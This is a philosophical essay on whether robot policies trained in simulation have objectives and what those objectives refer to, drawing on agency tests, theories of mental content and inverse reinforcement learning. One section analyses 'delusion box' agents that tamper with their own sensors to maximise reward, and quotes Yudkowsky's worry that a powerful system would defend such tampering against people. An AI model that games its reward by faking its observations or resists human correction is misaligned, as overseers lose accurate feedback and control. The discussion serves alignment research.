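Both tests so far examine what a system does in the world as it is, which can mislead. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. They object that the method of Orseau and colleagues might classify the rock as an agent, even though it is optimal for stopping the water purely by accident. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

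"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on ice that must go left or right to find cheese. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right is best. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped, a mouse that wanted the cheese and knew about the ice would go left. The test for an objective is to change the ice or the usual place of the cheese, give the mouse enough trials to adapt, and see whether its choices change.

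Further experiments distinguish goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this small model, so the procedure labels it as the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can change every relevant mechanism.

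A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching on its device in a cold room even if someone had replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies from reinforcement learning. A frozen policy, one whose weights no longer change, will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. The agent is therefore the training process. On this account, a typical sim-to-real transfer puts a policy produced by an agent on the robot, but not the agent itself.

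Everitt, who worked on the paper, called this inherited agency in the comments on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022). A spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers, while a "proper agent" such as a human can adapt without going through evolution again. Carey objected in the same discussion that the test requires someone to decide which parts of a physical system count as its policy, and that this choice may have no objectively right answer. MacDermott and colleagues similarly object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that one can draw the same mouse with or without separate variables for its policy and surroundings, and the procedure finds an agent in only one of the diagrams.

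### A thermostat and two walking robots

The table applies the three tests to a thermostat, a walking robot that follows a commanded speed without adapting, and a walking robot that adapts through memory. The thermostat's first and last entries come from the papers. All other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| System | Does a goal predict it better than a rule? | MEG | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
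|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About equally well | Up to 0.69 per on-off choice | No, but its designers would |
| Robot that tracks a commanded speed | Yes for leg movements, about equally well for speed | Zero toward speed alone, high toward matching the command | No, but retraining would |
| Robot that adapts through memory | Probably, if the agent models can learn | Positive, and higher once it has adapted | Yes, for changes that its memory can pick up |

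The disagreement is sharpest for the thermostat. Suppose the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and the thermostat always responds correctly. This has the same structure as the mouse that always gets the cheese, so the thermostat also scores 0.69, but it fails the adaptation test completely.

Whether it helps to describe the speed-tracking robot as having a goal depends largely on what the observer is trying to predict. The rule "if too slow, speed up" predicts the robot's speed as well as "it wants to match the command" does, as with a thermostat. A rule that predicts every joint movement would be enormous, which favors describing the robot by its goal, provided the observer can work out how a robot with that goal would move its legs.

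MEG for this robot also depends on which variables the target includes. Suppose the command is "forward" or "backward" with equal probability, and the robot always obeys. A preference for either direction predicts its movements no better than a coin flip, so MEG toward the direction alone is zero. MEG toward the direction and the command together is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction in the target for this kind of system. However, the resulting score measures how well the robot follows commands, and most people would say that the goal of going forward belongs to the operator. If someone reversed the wiring of its motors, the robot would probably fall over, and repeated falls would not change its policy.

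The robot with memory is the hardest to classify. Its weights are frozen, and the function from its history to its next action never changes, so on a strict reading it fails the adaptation test like any other frozen policy. But its gait does change when the floor becomes slippery, so if "policy" means the gait it settles into, it passes for that sort of change. The cube hand partly recovered in this way after the experimenters disabled a joint. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, treat adaptation as a matter of degree that can happen on different timescales. A cold person puts on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur. It seems more informative to report which changes a robot adapts to, and how fast, than to answer yes or no.

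Domain randomization trains policies on many such changes, since each new draw of friction or motor delay changes the effects of the robot's actions. A policy with memory can therefore learn to pass the adaptation test for the kinds of change included in training. But the reward function stays the same, so a policy that passes has learned to reach one outcome in different ways, and it could do this without representing that outcome.

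### Does internal structure matter?

Hubinger and colleagues would reject any purely behavioral test of whether a system is an optimizer, because for them that depends on the algorithm the system runs. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but the search for a way to do so was carried out by its designer, not by the cap. They also define a system's behavioral objective as the one that a perfect method for inferring goals from behavior would recover, and point out that even a brick has a trivial one, which is to behave like that brick. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also defines an agent by its internal architecture.

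Systems that work differently inside can behave alike in every trial and then behave differently in new conditions. A reactive walking policy and one that searches through footholds might cross the same test course equally well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge much of this problem. MEG measures behavior only under observed conditions, and they suggest that reverse-engineering a network could reveal its goals in a way that holds up when conditions change. In 2024 they considered such methods too immature to rely on.

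The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose ideas inspired all three tests, thought that the behavioral approach leaves out no further fact about whether a system has goals. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting what a system will do by treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and assuming that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, any system that this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense, and nothing more is required for it to have desires or goals. He readily applies the strategy to chess computers, clams and thermostats.

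This doesn't make goals imaginary. In a later passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett compares an Earthling, who predicts people's behavior from their beliefs and desires, with a Martian, who predicts it from physics. The Martian would find the Earthling's success inexplicable, because the Earthling relies on patterns that persist through many physical variations. A robot that reaches the same bowl from many starting positions shows a modest pattern of this kind.

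*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter standard, a unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and no single mechanical explanation covers just those cases, so "it wants food" unites facts that would otherwise look unrelated. A thermostat seems to fail this condition, since one simple mechanism explains everything it does. A walking policy that uses quite different leg movements to recover from a shove, a slope and a patch of ice is a better candidate.

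*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows how to reconstruct a causal model of a system's environment from the way its decisions respond to changes in that environment. In simulations with simple yes-or-no decisions, the method identified the causal structure with high accuracy even when the decisions were often well short of optimal. But the method requires knowing the system's utility function in advance, so it recovers what the system has learned about how the world works, which is part of its competence, and not its goal.

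Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to measure goal-directedness from the internal activity of language models. They trained a classifier on this activity, and it could distinguish models trained with feedback on a single word fragment per text from models trained with feedback on every fragment. It could also do this on a set of math problems it had not seen. This is evidence about how a model was trained, but it falls far short of identifying what, if anything, the model pursues.

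Dennett's view is hard to refute, because an internal difference that never affected behavior would be of little interest. But it gives only limited support to the idea that robots have goals, because Dennett also describes a design stance. People predict when an alarm clock will ring by assuming that it works as designed, without knowing about its gears or thinking that it wants to wake them. Orseau and colleagues left this stance out of their comparison. For a robot on its test course, it is a strong alternative to the goal explanation, since "it does what its engineers trained it to do" predicts a successful fetch just as well as "it wants the bowl". Dennett notes that the design stance predicts only designed behavior, so the two explanations can differ in conditions that the engineers did not prepare the robot for, where a goal still implies a prediction but the design stance does not.

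## What would make a learned objective refer to real-world states?

Even if a transferred policy has an objective, by Dennett's standard or a stricter one, it is still an open question what that objective is about. For a robot that stacks blocks, the natural description is "the block is on the target", but the policy only receives numbers from cameras and joints, and every block it encountered in training was a set of numbers in a simulator. Philosophers use "reference" for the link between an internal state and the thing it stands for, and "content" for what the state represents.

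*Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021), from DeepMind, trained a policy in simulation to put a red object on a blue one, with a green one in the way, and then ran it on a real arm without further training. The policy receives two camera images and the positions of the arm's motors. An episode succeeds if it ends with the red object above the blue one and their centers vertically aligned to within set thresholds. This criterion defines a stack, but it doesn't determine which objects any objective inside the network would refer to.

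### Five candidates

| The objective is about | It is satisfied when | How it could be satisfied with no physical block on the target |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reading | The camera image looks like a finished stack | Someone holds a photograph of a stack in front of the camera |
| The state estimate | The computed position of the block matches the target | The tracking software is off by the width of a block |
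| The simulator's variable | The number for the block's position in a simulator has the right value | The real block slips while a simulation running alongside shows it in place |
| "Whatever block is in front of me" | The object that plays the part of the block, in whatever surroundings the system is connected to, is on the target | Someone runs the policy in the simulator again |
| Physical blocks as such | A physical block is on the target, whether or not the system detects it | It could not be |

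In *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a policy trained in simulation pushes a yoga block to a fixed pose, and its only information about where the block is comes from a camera system's estimates. If those estimates were wrong, the policy would push the block to the wrong place with no sign of the error.

In *Real-is-Sim* (2025), the policy reads the state of a simulator even when it controls a real robot. The real arm copies the simulated arm, while images from real cameras keep correcting the positions of the simulated objects. Without that correction, the same setup runs purely in simulation. The hardware tests in *Robot Policy Transfer with Online Demonstrations* (2025) had no such correction. To keep the tests simple, the experimenters assumed that the real object was wherever a synchronized simulation put it, and fed the simulated position to the policy. The method still outperformed the methods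 it was compared with on the real arm, although the physical object did not affect the policy's input.

*Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a frozen policy that could place a single cube to arrange many. The policy's input has room for one object, so a second network chooses which cube fills the slot and switches to another once that cube is in place. If the frozen policy has an objective, it can hardly concern any particular cube; "whatever block is in front of me" fits better. A third network can shift the positions the policy receives, to steer the arm around cubes the policy has no information about. The cube being carried is then not quite where the policy's input puts it, and the goal may be displaced too, but the real cube still ends up where it should. An objective about the policy's own inputs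 would be satisfied at a different moment from one about the real cube.

### What theories of content imply for a frozen policy

Philosophers developed most theories of content using organisms such as frogs and bacteria as examples. In the leading family of theories, teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on its function, which usually means what evolution or learning selected it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys the main versions.

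According to Fred Dretske, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. It is unclear whether the magnets have the function of indicating magnetic north or oxygen-free mud, because evolution selected for both, since the bacteria reach the mud by following magnetic north. The stacking policy raises the same problem, because a network state that correlates with a finished stack also correlates with a certain pattern of pixels.

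Dretske replied in 1986 that a creature represents the distant thing if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearer signals could be what it represents instead. Domain randomization is a little like this, since the block's appearance keeps changing during training. But once the weights are frozen, the policy can't learn new ways to detect the block, and the images it responds to form a fixed set, however large. By this standard, the deployed policy has no determinate content about blocks. The standard is probably too strict, since it also seems to rule out such content in perception that animals are born with, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

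Karen Neander's version does better. On her account, a perceptual state represents what the system was selected to respond to. If the system responds to something nearer in the causal chain only as a means to that, the state doesn't represent the nearer thing. Lee and colleagues used teacher-student training, in which the teachers read the exact positions of simulated objects. The student, a camera policy, responds to pixels as a means of responding to those positions, so by Neander's condition its states don't represent the pixels. But the objects were simulated, so no physical block played any causal role in training.

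Ruth Millikan explains what a system's states represent by how the system uses them. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and its visual signal means "frog food" because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food there. The stacking policy's movements earned reward for the teachers only when the simulated block was where the movements required it to be, so the content is again simulated blocks. Millikan's account also needs one part of the system to produce the signal and another to use it. These parts are easy to identify when a tracker feeds a policy, but harder to identify in a single network that goes from images to movements. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the more general point that teleosemantics explains the content of states by assuming a system already organized to use them.

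An objective is more like a desire than a perception. David Papineau holds that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favor it. But a rewarded episode in the simulator contained a chain of effects: the arm moved, the simulated block moved, the success condition became true, and the reward went up. Papineau chooses the most immediate effect that the desire as a whole produces, though critics doubt that this rule always picks out a single effect. It is even less clear how to apply the rule to a network in which nobody has found a component that works like a desire.

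So theories based on history tend to imply that the objective refers to simulated blocks, which is odd for a robot stacking real ones. Its objective would concern things it can no longer affect, and each real stack would be a failure, or at best irrelevant.

I think the history supports this less firmly than it seems. Training included no physical blocks, so it never favored policies that responded to simulated blocks over policies that responded to physical ones. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which adapts teleosemantics to AI systems, cites a similar complaint from Jerry Fodor. If all the flies in a frog's world are small dark things and all the small dark things are flies, selection can't determine which of the two the frog represents. In the simulator, "simulated block" and "whatever block is in front of me" picked out the same objects in every episode. The second description has the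 advantage of still applying after the transfer. An interpretationist like Dennett would reach a similar answer more directly, since the description that best predicts the robot at its workbench is about the block on the workbench.

History-based theories also have limited use in robotics. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that forms by chance in a swamp. On standard versions of teleosemantics, Swampman has no beliefs or desires, because nothing selected his brain states for anything. Similarly, if one training run in a simulator and another on a real arm happened to end with exactly the same weights, the two policies would have different contents on these theories. They would still behave identically in every possible test, so the difference in content would not help anyone predict what a robot will do next.

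### Do hardware trials change the selection history?

Engineers test policies on hardware and keep the ones that work. This looks like selection too, and it involves real blocks.

The mildest form is to choose among finished policies. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports trials of 960 simulation-trained policies on a real robot reaching for a red cube. An engineer who keeps the best of them has put that policy on the robot because it reaches real cubes. This fits Larry Wright's analysis of function, quoted in an earlier version of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Roughly, a thing's function is Z if Z results from its being there and it is there because it does Z. But the analysis counts too many things as functions, as Wright conceded. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, the analysis implies that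 the function of his grip is to conduct electricity.

Among the 960 policies, those that coped with unfamiliar cube colors in simulation also tended to do better on the real robot. The hardware trials therefore seem to have selected for robust vision, which is a part of competence. There is no sign that the policies differed in what their objectives referred to, so the trials had no such difference to select on.

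Real blocks have more influence on the policy when engineers adjust the simulator after checks on hardware, as they did in OpenAI's block-turning project. If real blocks had behaved differently, the engineers would have chosen different domain randomization ranges, and the policy would have learned different weights, even though it never touched a real block in training.

Retraining on real episodes is the clearest way to make a learned objective refer to real-world states. Lee and colleagues ran their simulation-trained policy on real robots, recorded the results, and trained a new policy on the recordings. In one variant, the new policy learned only from episodes that ended with the red object on the blue one, so its weights were shaped partly by real objects ending up stacked. Some philosophers hold that recent selection determines function, so a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying,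 although its ancestors' wings were. By that standard, the function of a policy with enough retraining would concern real blocks, and its simulated past would no longer matter.

A similar debate exists about language models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares their training to natural selection because training retains the weights that reduce prediction error. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it hard to identify any world-directed function in training that only predicts text. It discusses Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that later training, which pushes outputs to match the facts, could supply one. Retraining a robot on hardware would play the same role.

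*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea to argue that an artificial system's states can acquire content as the system interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into patterns of success and failure. A frozen policy doesn't gain content this way from its own successes, because its weights are the same after a thousand real stacks as before.

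Engineers' intentions also complicate the teleosemantic account. Teleosemantics tries to explain where content comes from, so the selection it appeals to can't depend on someone's thoughts. Engineers who keep a policy because it stacks blocks are already thinking about blocks, and any reference the policy gets this way is borrowed from them. Shea allows functions that come from design, and borrowed reference may be good enough for many purposes. But a policy built to stack real blocks would have this kind of reference before its first hardware trial, and would keep it even if it dropped every block, so a successful transfer is no evidence for it.

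### Brains in vats and virtual blocks

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagined a brain that has always lived in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences. He argued that the brain's word "tree" doesn't refer to real trees, because neither the brain nor anything that supplies its experiences has ever had contact with them. If the word refers to anything, it refers to the trees in the brain's simulated experience, or to the electrical signals or parts of the program that produce them. By the same reasoning, a policy that has only ever run in a simulator has no objective about physical blocks.

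Two details make the robot a harder case than Putnam's. First, Putnam stipulated that the machinery had no intelligent designers, which rules out a link to real trees through someone who knew about them. Simulators do have designers, who model the simulated blocks on real ones. Second, Putnam's brain stays in its vat, while the policy moves from the simulator to the real world. Philosophers who discuss people moved unknowingly from one environment to another often hold that their words keep the old reference at first and acquire a new one after a long stay. A person's words can shift because the person keeps learning, but a policy with frozen weights does not, so it is hard to see what would change its reference unless being connected to real blocks is enough by itself.

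David Chalmers has argued, in *The Virtual and the Real* (2017) and elsewhere, that virtual objects are real digital objects, patterns in a computer that affect one another and users. On this view, an objective about simulated blocks refers to something real, though not to physical blocks. Chalmers distinguishes kinds of thing whose virtual versions are genuine instances, such as calculators, from kinds whose virtual versions are not, such as cats. A virtual wooden block, like a virtual cat, is not a genuine instance of its kind. It is less clear whether a virtual block is a genuine instance of "an object that can rest on another and stay there". If the objective is that abstract, both simulated and physical blocks might satisfy it.

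### Agents that can alter their own observations

The difference between a sensor reading and the world matters most for a system that can tamper with its sensors. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied idealized agents that plan ahead and have access to a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they arrive. If oᵉ is the observation that the environment sends, the agent receives

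o = d(a, oᵉ)

where a is its action and the agent itself chooses the function d. For a stacking robot, a picture of a finished stack taped over the camera would do.

An agent that maximizes reward will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that it expects without using the box.

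1. With the box, the agent can set its reward to 1, so using the box is worth at least P.
2. Without the box, it gets r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so refraining is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P).
3. Using the box is therefore better whenever P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 needs to be about 67% sure.

Giving an agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't help if the goal is a condition on its observations. In Ring and Orseau's setup, agents can use a box to fake their observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If faking the right observations takes 3 steps and earning them takes 10, a 1 in 128 chance that faking works is enough to make the box worthwhile. An agent that tries to predict its observations also uses the box because it can make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying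 on the box, since it learns nothing about its environment from faked observations.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy. The agent first learns a model of its environment, and its utility function then scores the hidden states of the model instead of the observations:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is a possible history of the model's hidden states.

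In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three on-off variables, and the agent observes two of them. It scores a point whenever its action matches the third. That hidden variable always repeats the previous value of one of the visible variables, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. The agent could use a delusion box to set its observations to anything it likes, but Hibbard proves that it doesn't. Using the box would make it lose track of the hidden variable, because the environment departs from its usual sequence at random in 1% of steps.

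Hibbard acknowledges that the proof covers only particular examples, and that if the environment were fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model would have no further reason to observe it. The designers must also describe the target before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in the model or more than one thing.

Hibbard remarks in passing that the variable in the utility function belongs to the agent's model and not to the environment, and this is the most important point for the question of reference. The agent has a reason to keep its estimates accurate, which is an improvement on a goal about observations. But it still scores its model, and the score concerns the world only if the model's variable corresponds to something in the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone whose model classes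 a pistol on the table as a hair dryer, and who then tries to dry their hair with it.

### Translating a goal from one world model to another

An agent may also replace its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, which would leave the goal undefined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. A goal about observations avoids the crisis because the set of possible observations stays the same. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the world.

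The proposed solution is to find a function φ that translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which translates a state and then scores the result. A second function translates in the opposite direction, and a search procedure adjusts both functions until each model, once translated, predicts nearly the same movements and observations as the other.

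de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the procedure matched the ends with the ends, and the agent's goal became the right end of the longer corridor, as one would hope.

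The result depends on the goal being at a place the agent can recognize. Suppose the goal had been the third of the four positions. The same translation would give the fourth of the five positions a utility of 1 and the third a utility of about 0.5. The agent would go to the position next to the right end, although "third from the left" describes the original goal just as well. The two models fit together equally well whichever description was intended, and only the designers could say which they meant.

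Moving from a simulator to a real workbench also replaces one set of objects with another. Simulated blocks are perfectly rigid and have exact edges, while real ones have chips and worn corners. A frozen policy has no procedure for translating its goal to the new objects, so the engineers do it when they choose and calibrate the cameras and decide which real object counts as the block. De Blanc's method assumes that the agent's observations and actions stay the same in both models, and engineers work hard to make that roughly true of the robot.

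Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) generalizes the difficulty. People mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly. For example, they want other people to be happy, not just to appear happy. But these inferred things are variables in a person's model of the world, and some of those variables, like ghosts, correspond to nothing real. The pointers problem is to determine what in the world, if anything, a model's variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a related worry about tables and chairs, because models at different levels of detail don't line up perfectly.

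Wentworth sees some hope in concepts like "tree". Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells you about others, so a very different mind could pick out the same pattern. Blocks are similarly promising because they keep their shape, stay where someone puts them and support other blocks, so a system that predicts how objects move would benefit from representing them. A commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that any general method of matching models would be enough, because the agent also has preferences about how to carry its values over to a new model. A stacking policy presumably has no such preferences, so for robots the engineers again have to choose.

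Wentworth also points out that behavior depends only on an agent's estimates. As long as the estimates are accurate, an agent that cares about the block and one that cares about its estimate of the block act alike. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to create a situation where the candidate objectives in the table would lead to different behavior.

### Can training point a goal at the world?

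Eliezer Yudkowsky of the research institute MIRI made the best-known pessimistic claim about reference in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues in item 19 that no one knows how to use loss functions, sensory inputs or rewards to make a system's goals point at particular things in its environment, rather than at fairly shallow functions of its sense data and reward. He allows that this could happen by accident, and thinks it partly did in humans. But he argues that current methods, working as designed, would at best produce a system that pursues some known function of what it senses. He thinks this would be fatal if the system were powerful enough, because no function of a webcam image guarantees that the world outside the image is all right. This is the same problem as the delusion box, except that the agent can also defend the box against people.

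Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, replied that this misunderstands what reward does. He argues that reward shapes a network's computations, but the network need not come to value the reward or the data that carries it. Its values depend on which computations the rewards happened to strengthen, and these may well be about things in the world. Turner adds that nobody knows how to make a trained system care about its sense data either.

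Turner and Yudkowsky agree on more than the tone suggests. Turner does not claim to know a reliable way to give a superintelligent system human-compatible values. In item 16 of the same list, Yudkowsky denies that training a system on a loss function makes it pursue that function. They disagree about what goals to expect by default, and about whether the problem should be framed as a search for a safe function of sense data. I find Turner more persuasive about the default, because item 16 removes much of the reason to expect a goal about sense data in particular.

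Robots trained in simulation seem at first to be a counterexample to item 19. In a simulator, engineers can base the reward on a block's actual position, which a camera-based policy never receives as input. The reward for Lee and colleagues' teachers depended on where the simulated objects were, so manipulating the images could not have raised it. Engineers could also add episodes containing photographs of finished stacks and give no reward for them. This would favor policies that respond to blocks over policies that respond to pictures, at least for the kinds of picture the engineers thought of.

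Yudkowsky could reply that this determines what the reward refers to but not what the network's objective refers to. Item 21 of the list explains why that gap might persist. When a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief, but training doesn't correct a goal that differs from the intended one only in situations it did not include. A policy that misjudges where the block is will drop it and lose reward. If the simulator contains no photographs or tracking errors, a policy with an objective about the image gets the same reward as one with an objective about the block. Successful transfer is therefore good evidence that training corrected the policy's beliefs, but little evidence about which objective it has.

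Transfer gives Turner only slightly more support. The deployed policy keeps stacking blocks without receiving any reward, as one would expect if reward had shaped it but was never its goal. But a policy organized around a pattern in the image would keep stacking too. A robot's behavior would bear on the dispute only if the robot could tape a picture over its own camera, could predict what would happen if it did, and still stacked the blocks instead. A reactive policy makes no such predictions, so its leaving the camera alone is no evidence about what its objective refers to.

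## Can success on hardware tell rival goals apart?

People who credit a transferred robot with a goal often rely on a short argument:

1. The policy succeeds on real hardware.
2. An objective about real objects would explain its success.
3. Therefore, the policy probably has such an objective.

Both premises can be true without making the conclusion likely. A burglary would explain an open window, but so would a warm evening. The open window is evidence of a burglary only if windows are open more often after burglaries than on ordinary evenings. Similarly, success on hardware is evidence that a policy has an objective about real objects only if policies with such an objective succeed more often than policies without one.

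### A worked example

Take an arm that learned in simulation to put a block on a target. It receives camera images and a tracking program's estimate of the block's position, and it has just passed a series of hardware trials. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis H after the result E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / Σ P(E | H′) · P(H′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses under consideration. The priors and chances of passing below are invented for illustration.

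| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of passing | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objective | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Objective about the block in front of the arm | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Objective about the state estimate | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Policy keyed to a simulator artifact | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The probability of an objective about the real block has risen from 20% to 24%, but only because the artifact hypothesis became much less likely and the other three hypotheses gained in proportion. "No objective" is still twice as likely as "objective about the block". More trials of the same kind would not help much, because even eliminating the artifact hypothesis would raise the probability of an objective about the block only to 25%.

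The crucial assumption is that all three kinds of policy are equally likely to pass. The case for this is that they all went through the same training, which favored any policy that put simulated blocks on targets, for whatever reason. Tracking errors don't obviously make the chances unequal either. A policy with an objective about the block still has to find the block, and if it relies on the tracker, a bad estimate will mislead it just as much.

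A policy without an objective may cope less well with trials far outside the training conditions. If its chance of passing them were 0.60 instead of 0.90, the posterior probability that the policy has no objective would fall to 39%, and the probability of each of the two kinds of objective would rise to 29%. Such trials could therefore be evidence of an objective, but they would not show whether it concerned the block or the estimate.

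Successful transfer is evidence that a policy doesn't depend on something only the simulator supplies, such as unnaturally clean images or impossible physics. This is why engineers learn so much from hardware trials. The evidence applies to objectives as well as skills, since a policy pursuing an objective that only a rendering quirk could satisfy would not reliably get real blocks onto targets.

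### Tests that would separate the hypotheses

The remedy is to test the policy in conditions where the hypotheses predict different behavior. Suppose the tracker follows a removable marker on the block and the policy receives the target position as an input.

| Test | No objective | Objective about the block | Objective about the estimate | Keyed to an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transfer | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
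| New target given as input | Goes to the new target if training varied it | Same | Same | Fails |
| Tracker reading shifted by 5 cm, with the block visible to the camera | Depends on which input training taught it to rely on | Block lands on the target, if the policy can detect the error | Block lands 5 cm off | Fails |
| Choice between moving the block and moving only the marker | Repeats whatever its inputs trigger | Moves the block | Moves the marker, if that is easier | No clear prediction |

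Changing the goal input shows whether the outcome is fixed in the network, but it doesn't distinguish between the first three hypotheses, because reactive policies can follow commands too.

Falsifying the estimate is more informative than running plain trials. Suppose the block still lands on the real target, and that the chance of this was 0.80 with an objective about the block, 0.30 with no objective, and 0.05 for each of the others. From the posteriors above, the probability of an objective about the block rises to about 55%, which no number of plain trials could achieve. But this result depends on how the engineers trained the policy. If they had included tracker errors in the simulator, a reactive policy would also have learned to trust the camera. The chance of the block landing on the real target with no objective would then be nearer 0.80, and "no objective" would again be twice as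 likely as "objective about the block".

Making a system choose between the block and the marker comes closest to testing what its objective is about, but only if the system can predict what happens when the marker comes off.

### Objectives about simulator variables

The example leaves out an objective about the number that records the block's position in a simulator, because this objective predicts no particular behavior unless one also specifies what the system believes about its situation. If the system believes it is in the simulator, it will stack real blocks exactly as it stacked simulated ones. If it is certain that it is running on hardware, nothing it does can change the number, so the objective gives it no reason to prefer any action. If it is unsure, it will probably still stack, since stacking might help and has no downside under this objective. An objective about the simulator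 is therefore compatible with both successful transfer and a robot that sits idle.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer who knows exactly what a system is trying to maximize still may not be able to predict its choices, because they also depend on its beliefs. In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B to get the best average outcome for patients. The AI could believe either of two causal models of the disease, which agree on everything observable, including the results of each treatment. Under both models, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI picks B. If the patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level, the models disagree. Under one, B works for 80% and A for 20%. Under the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. An observer who has seen only the earlier choices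 can't tell which model the AI believes, and so can't tell which treatment it will pick next.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that an agent's observed behavior sometimes rules out certain choices in a new situation, which is more likely if the new condition was already common in the data. This is a reason to expect predictions about robots to be better in trials that resemble the training simulators, but those trials are also the least useful for telling rival goals apart.

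*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) starts from a related problem in economics. Ordinary choices don't reveal an agent's beliefs if the value of an outcome can depend on the circumstances. Expected utility multiplies probability by value, so a belief of 0.9 with a value of 1 has the same effect as a belief of 0.1 with a value of 9. A system that always acts as though it were in a simulator might be nearly sure that it is in one, or it might think this unlikely but care much more about what happens there.

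### Many rewards fit one behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that a large set of reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the underlying theorem. A policy π is optimal for the rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

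(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state, P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a holds the corresponding probabilities when the agent takes action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each state. The inequality therefore means that switching to a different action would never lead, on average, to a better state.

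Setting every reward to zero always satisfies this condition, so any behavior could have come from an agent with no preferences. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each doesn't change whether the condition holds. Amin and Singh call these ambiguities representational and regard the changes of scale as harmless, like quoting a price in cents instead of dollars.

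Their other kind, experimental unidentifiability, is more serious. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is slightly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it when this doesn't lengthen the trip. The agent's behavior in a second maze shows that y is rewarding, and its behavior in a third shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

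*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes an ambiguity that involves no change of scale. For any function Φ of the state, one can replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

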